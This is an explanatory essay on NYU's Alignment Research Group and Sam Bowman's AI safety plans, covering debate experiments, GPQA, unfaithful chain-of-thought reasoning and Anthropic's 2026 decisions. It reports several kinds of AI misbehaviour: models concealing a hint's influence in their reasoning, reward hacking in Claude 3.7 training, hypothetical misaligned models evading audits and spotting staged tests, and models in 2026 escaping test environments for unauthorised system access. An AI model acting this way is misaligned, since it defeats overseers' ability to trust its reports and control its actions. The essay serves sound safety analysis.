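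GPT-4's weakness as a liar was clearer. Human advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13%. Judges did worse when GPT-4 was defending the right answer, perhaps because they never caught it in a lie and so never knew whether to trust it. GPT-4 also repeated itself, with 35% of the quoted text in AI debates having appeared earlier in the session, compared with 3% in human debates.

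In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to debate copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. The researchers also tried a one-round version in which neither side could reply, which made a debate look the same as two separate advisers defending opposite answers. Judges still did best with the models trained for debate, so this training seems to make a model's arguments more useful even when it can't rebut the other side.

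Judges answering questions about science fiction stories start with no opinion, so they are easier to persuade than people who already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with differing beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one AI adviser. This is good evidence that debate helps with more than short stories, but it doesn't show whether judges could follow a debate about a subject they lack the skill to understand.

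### GPQA and the gap between experts and everyone else

Anyone who read the QuALITY stories could answer the questions, so the debate judges lacked only information. GPQA, a test that Rein, Bowman and six others released in 2023, has questions that most people can't answer even with the internet. Five of GPQA's eight authors also co-wrote the 2023 debate paper, though the ARG's name was not on the test.

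Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. Random guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.

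That gap between experts and other skilled people is useful for a sandwiching experiment, where non-experts must get reliable answers without knowing the subject. Rein had this sort of problem in mind. Rein said in an interview that thinking about scalable oversight was mainly what had shown existing evaluations to be inadequate. The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript of the interview in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. The interviewer introduced GPQA as a test of ability used by every major AI lab.

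Researchers now often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Models have improved substantially on it since GPT-4, which makes it less useful for sandwiching, as happened with MMLU.

### Reasoning that leaves out an influence

In his founding post, Bowman also asked how far a model's stated reasoning could diverge from its behaviour. Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman studied this in a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Those steps would be very useful to supervisors if they showed how a model had reached its answer.

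Turpin and the others added material to prompts to favour a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) says that this shifted the models' answers significantly, but that their written reasoning did not mention the influence. Suppose a user asks a medical question and adds that the answer is probably B. A model may choose B because of that remark and then write a plausible argument from the patient's symptoms. A supervisor who checks only the argument cannot tell that the remark mattered. Later researchers found similar behaviour in models trained specifically to reason at length, some of which wrote that they saw no hint while using one.

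*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation may leave out one cause and still describe others accurately. But the omission is a problem for a supervisor under either definition of faithfulness, because the missing cause may be the one that made the answer wrong.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

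Bowman's founding post also mentions a contest that several members had helped with, though it was a wider collaboration and not an ARG project. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won third prizes of $5,000, and the judges awarded no second or grand prize. In one winning task, models had to copy sentences exactly, including the spelling mistakes. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistakes, apparently because they had learned the patterns of normal text more strongly. Another task redefined π as 462 and included questions that depended on the new value. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell at first as models grew, but recovered in sufficiently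 large ones. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on all the inverse scaling tasks either followed this pattern or stayed level.

### Who left and who leads the group now

The dates of Bowman's leadership are unclear. He writes on his homepage that he led the ARG "during 2022-24", but a notice from NYU (2026), dated 30 July, still lists him as a leader and mentions no change of leadership. The other leaders it lists are He He and Mengye Ren, both assistant professors of computer science and data science.

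He He was involved from early on. NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*, a student profile with text from 2022, describes Pfau as a member of the ARG supervised jointly by Bowman and He He, though it lists only He He as a faculty adviser. Pfau was trying to demonstrate cases in which language models fail to carry honest behaviour over to new situations, one of the topics in the founding post. According to He He's web page *PhD students*, the two professors also shared a postdoctoral researcher, Shi Feng, who left in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University.

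Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 debate paper, was a research scientist at NYU. Michael later ran the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, and then moved to Meta to work on AI safety, evaluation and alignment. Michael's homepage still lists debate as a special interest, for both training and testing models.

Rein worked at the AI company Cohere before doing research with Bowman. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, now lists him on its technical staff, alongside Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching. His work there is closer to GPQA than to debate. The AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) covers a method that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The method gave Claude Opus 4.5 a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50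 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long.

Turpin has continued to study what models reveal about themselves. His publication list, *Miles Turpin*, includes a paper on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection, and a 2025 paper on training models to state in their reasoning when they are exploiting a flaw in how developers reward them. The 2025 paper addresses a question Bowman put on the ARG's list in 2022, whether further training can bring a model's stated reasoning closer to its behaviour.

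The July 2026 notice describes the ARG's aims in almost the same words as the group's original home page and names no current project. NYU issued the notice because Microsoft had chosen the group for its External Red Team Alliance. A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by trying to make it fail. Microsoft said no single internal team had all the languages and specialist knowledge this work now requires. The ARG is one of 18 university groups in the alliance, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). It received $25,000 to spend on its research as it likes, the same amount as the University of Washington. At the salary Bowman advertised in 2023, that would pay one postdoctoral researcher for just over three months.

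## What does Bowman say an AI developer must do, and how has the advice fared?

In September 2024, two years into his leave, Bowman published *The Checklist*, a list of what Anthropic or a similar company would need to do before AI became broadly superhuman. In 2025 he added a plan for aligning AI systems without fully understanding them. Anthropic has since done several things he recommended. It tests its models for misalignment, it let an outside organisation assess how much its research is speeding up, and it delayed a major training run. But the list also requires a way to align superhuman AI, and in September 2026 the company's head of alignment science wrote that it had no plan for that yet.

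### The assumptions and the three stages

Bowman presented the list as his own best guess, and it did not commit Anthropic to anything. He expected most people at the company to disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman's planning starts from transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He assumed that TAI is possible and will probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's. It could then speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within months or years. Those systems could pursue large goals for long periods without supervision, and could do extraordinary damage if companies released them carelessly. Steering them would take real effort, and more as they became more capable. He considered all of this plausible enough to plan for, but not certain.

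In the first stage, preparation, the best models still fall short of TAI. In the second, they are roughly as capable as people and do much of the safety research, which Bowman calls making AI "do our homework". In the third, they are broadly superhuman, and he lists no tasks for this stage. A company that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error, and he hopes governments and other legitimate institutions will be making the big decisions.

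Bowman matched the stages to the levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards Anthropic promises to how dangerous its models are. He put early TAI at AI Safety Level 4 and superhuman systems at Level 5, though he took the list of tasks more seriously than the division into stages.

### How the tasks depend on one another

Most of the tasks fall in the first stage. Bowman called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in that stage, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. Safety researchers can't study the most capable models unless their company has access to them. A company that keeps up while being demonstrably safe also makes it harder for rivals to argue that such safety is impossible or too expensive.

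The company then has to align early TAI well enough to use it for research. Bowman didn't think the alignment had to be perfect, because people would keep the highest-stakes decisions for themselves and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But he thought TAI also had to be safe outside the company, where experts wouldn't be watching it closely, because the company would need to sell it to survive and he wanted other people to benefit from it. The "central pillar" of this work was scalable oversight, the subject of his 2022 experiment.

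Since alignment will probably be imperfect, the company also needs safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Automated systems would monitor what the model does, and people would spot-check it. Experts would deliberately build misaligned models to test whether those models could get past the safeguards. Bowman thought that in the first stage this work might matter as much as conventional alignment work, because researchers can more easily measure progress on the worst case.

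All this work has to produce evidence for a safety case, a report supporting the claim that a system is safe under stated conditions. Bowman proposed safety cases because he didn't think anyone could write detailed tests in advance for models near human level. Since models may recognise when people are testing them, the developer would also need to show that its tests still work. He recommended keeping a few draft safety cases up to date and choosing research projects by how likely they were to contribute to one.

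At Anthropic, the board must then judge the safety case, with support from a trust that appoints some of its members. Bowman expected the board to decide reasonably, but outsiders would have little reason to rely on its judgment. He suggested that Anthropic commit to deferring to independent organisations once they had enough technical skill. He thought the lack of such organisations was the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address, because an adjudicator must be independent of the companies it judges.

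Bowman said Anthropic would have to stop if its safeguards weren't good enough. He wanted it to be able to pause until they were, with no guarantee of how long that would take. A pause could mean cancelling major releases and might threaten the company's survival, so he wanted it to prepare its finances, staff and systems beforehand.

Bowman's advice also covered AI welfare, with a small programme in the first stage and a much larger effort in the second, when AI systems would at least act as though they had preferences and emotions. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the forum, worried that burdensome concessions to near-term systems would weaken Anthropic against less scrupulous rivals and so raise the risk of disaster. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that models learn from examples of how people have treated earlier ones, so treating early systems well could also make later ones safer.

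### The LeCun Test

Bowman wanted the RSP to be strict enough to prevent disasters without triggering a clearly unnecessary pause. To check whether such a policy is well written, he proposed the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who is sceptical about catastrophic risks. In the test's hypothetical scenario, another developer adopts the policy as binding but hands it to someone who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. The policy passes if that developer would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone could see. Bowman compared this to a company that doubts anyone will hack it but still gets some protection from following a cybersecurity standard.

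A commenter called aysja argued that Anthropic's own policy failed the test. If a model crossed a danger threshold, one of the policy's first steps was to check whether the evaluation had been too conservative, and a sceptic could use that step to explain away almost any result. *The current state of RSPs* objects more broadly that nobody knows how to write a policy that passes the test unless it is extremely conservative.

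Bowman's safety cases make the problem worse, because a sceptic would decide whether the evidence was good enough. Bowman saw this difficulty, and wrote that it was hard to see how the RSP could pass without outside adjudicators.

### Does the plan assume the hardest step?

Bowman wrote that before the second stage ends, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment, or solved a related problem such as corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction and shutdown. He expected AI systems that do research at about human level to do much of the work.

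Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared this to the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan has a question mark where the second step should be. He liked the LeCun Test and thought we would be far better off if companies carried out the list. But he objected that the list gave no method for aligning superhuman AI and no reason to think that careful work would find one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that AI should take a growing part in safety research, but that developers can't just hope an "AI scientist" will solve alignment.

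Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that the plan did not address competition between developers or whether the people controlling AI would use it well. He argued that even well-meaning people could make philosophical mistakes in such a new situation, and that Bowman seemed to leave these questions to institutions without asking whether they could handle them. This criticism is a little unfair, since Bowman wanted to use second-stage AI to help people forecast, reach agreement and make better decisions. But he offered no plan for institutions that remain unfit even with that help, or for a government that wants to misuse the technology.

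Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different end point, in which developers aim for AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to defer to, even on questions people can't check. The US government and its allies would then stop anyone from building much smarter systems for several years, while the trusted ones worked out what to do next. Greenblatt also wanted stronger security than Bowman did early in the second stage, because a stolen model that greatly speeds up AI research would be so valuable.

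Greenblatt admitted he had no strong proposal for making those systems trustworthy, beyond getting AI to do a huge amount of research. So this plan is also incomplete, but probably less so, because people can still roughly follow what a system does when it isn't much smarter than they are. The plan depends more on governments, and another commenter doubted that the United States could enforce such a halt worldwide.

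Bowman did not reply beneath any of these three comments. Oliver Habryka, who had posted the piece on the forum with Bowman's permission, had warned readers that Bowman would be travelling and might not answer. Bowman's next plan addressed part of Mowshowitz's objection by giving a procedure for aligning the systems that would do the research.

### A plan for not understanding alignment in time

Bowman described that plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He argued that researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough by the time AI can do much of their work, but that they might still be able to notice when a model has turned out badly and try again.

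The developer trains a model with today's methods and audits it several times during training. Auditors might examine its internal workings or try to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward. The developer then undoes the later part of the training, fixes the problem and repeats the process until no warning signs remain. It releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. If training keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes its plans and explains as well as it can why alignment looks intractable.

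Bowman hypothesized that this process would probably end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model that got through would very likely be aligned. He thought no single test would be reliable enough, but that half a dozen good, largely independent tests could catch any dangerously misaligned model at about human level. To pass them all, such a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones.

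Repeating the process makes a pass less reassuring. Suppose the tests catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts go wrong, then out of 2,000 attempts, 1,000 aligned models and 50 misaligned ones would pass, so about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 95% of attempts go wrong, 100 aligned models and 95 misaligned ones would pass, so nearly half are misaligned. A developer that sees repeated failures should suspect that most attempts go wrong and trust the eventual success less.

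Retraining can also favour models that happen to evade the tests. Bowman thought that a developer with excellent versions of all the tests he had in mind might retrain thousands of times without weakening them much, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of attempts could be too many.

Bowman acknowledged that the plan "largely gives up" on making principled, highly confident arguments for safety, which *The Checklist* seemed to count on. A safety case built on the plan would therefore rest mainly on tests that found nothing wrong. He also expected the plan to stop working for substantially superhuman systems, which might find ways around the tests that no person would think of. For those systems he again relied on AI researchers to find better methods, so Mowshowitz's objection still applies to the final step.

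### Can a company judge its own models?

Bowman, whose group specialises in evaluation, took an early example of the process from Anthropic's own work. Anthropic publishes its test results for each major model in a system card. The one for Claude 3.7, released in 2025, reports that partly trained versions showed signs of reward hacking on programming tasks. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the later training.

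This shows that audits can catch and reduce a fault that is visible in a model's work, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch a model trying to hide something. Bowman wrote that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is only partly reassuring, because misalignment that escapes every test may also go unnoticed.

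The same essay includes the sentence "We have not yet failed badly at alignment", a claim that would be harder to make now. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

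Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it tests its own models, because it designs the tests, decides which results count as warning signs and pays for any retraining. Bowman conceded that many findings would be ambiguous and that developers would have to take competition into account. He thought it prudent to investigate more deeply when rivals weren't already taking much greater risks. By that standard, developers could investigate less in a race, when careful testing would matter most.

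The board is only a partial answer. In 2024 Stein-Perlman pointed out that it consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person. Another commenter replied that the trust would soon be able to appoint a majority of its members.

The independent evaluator METR has come closer to the outside role Bowman wanted someone to fill. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

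That finding supports the case for outside reviewers, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also gave only an assessment, whereas Bowman wanted adjudicators whose decisions the company would follow.

### Entering the second stage without a plan for the third

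On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Bowman treats a large AI-driven speed-up in research as a mark of the second stage in his scheme, when developers must finish working out how to align superhuman systems.

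*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two Anthropic researchers who doubt that the company is ready. Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI still hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe.

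Anthropic's conduct fits Bowman's advice better on readiness to pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest part of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers thieves would need to copy the model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

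The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

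These are real sacrifices, but Bowman had described a more demanding pause, lasting until the safeguards are adequate, however long that takes. Anthropic instead named the month when it expected to resume. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The transfer of staff may matter more if it lasts.

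### Is it right to stay near the frontier?

Aysja complained in 2024 that Bowman never weighed the benefits of working at the frontier against the danger of advancing it. Much of the first-stage work, such as developing safeguards and drafting safety cases, might be possible slightly behind the frontier.

Jacob Coxon made the objection more forcefully when resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Marks agreed that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Huamani notes that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

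Bowman's argument for staying near the frontier is sound but incomplete. A company far behind can't examine the models that matter most, and few rivals would notice if it paused. But every leading developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and by acting on it they leave one another less of the time his bumpers plan needs. If alignment proves slow and expensive, he wrote, the plan works only if competition and regulation let developers take as long as they need.

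A single company can't create those conditions, and many people in the industry have said so. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that summer was a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls to put in place during a slowdown.
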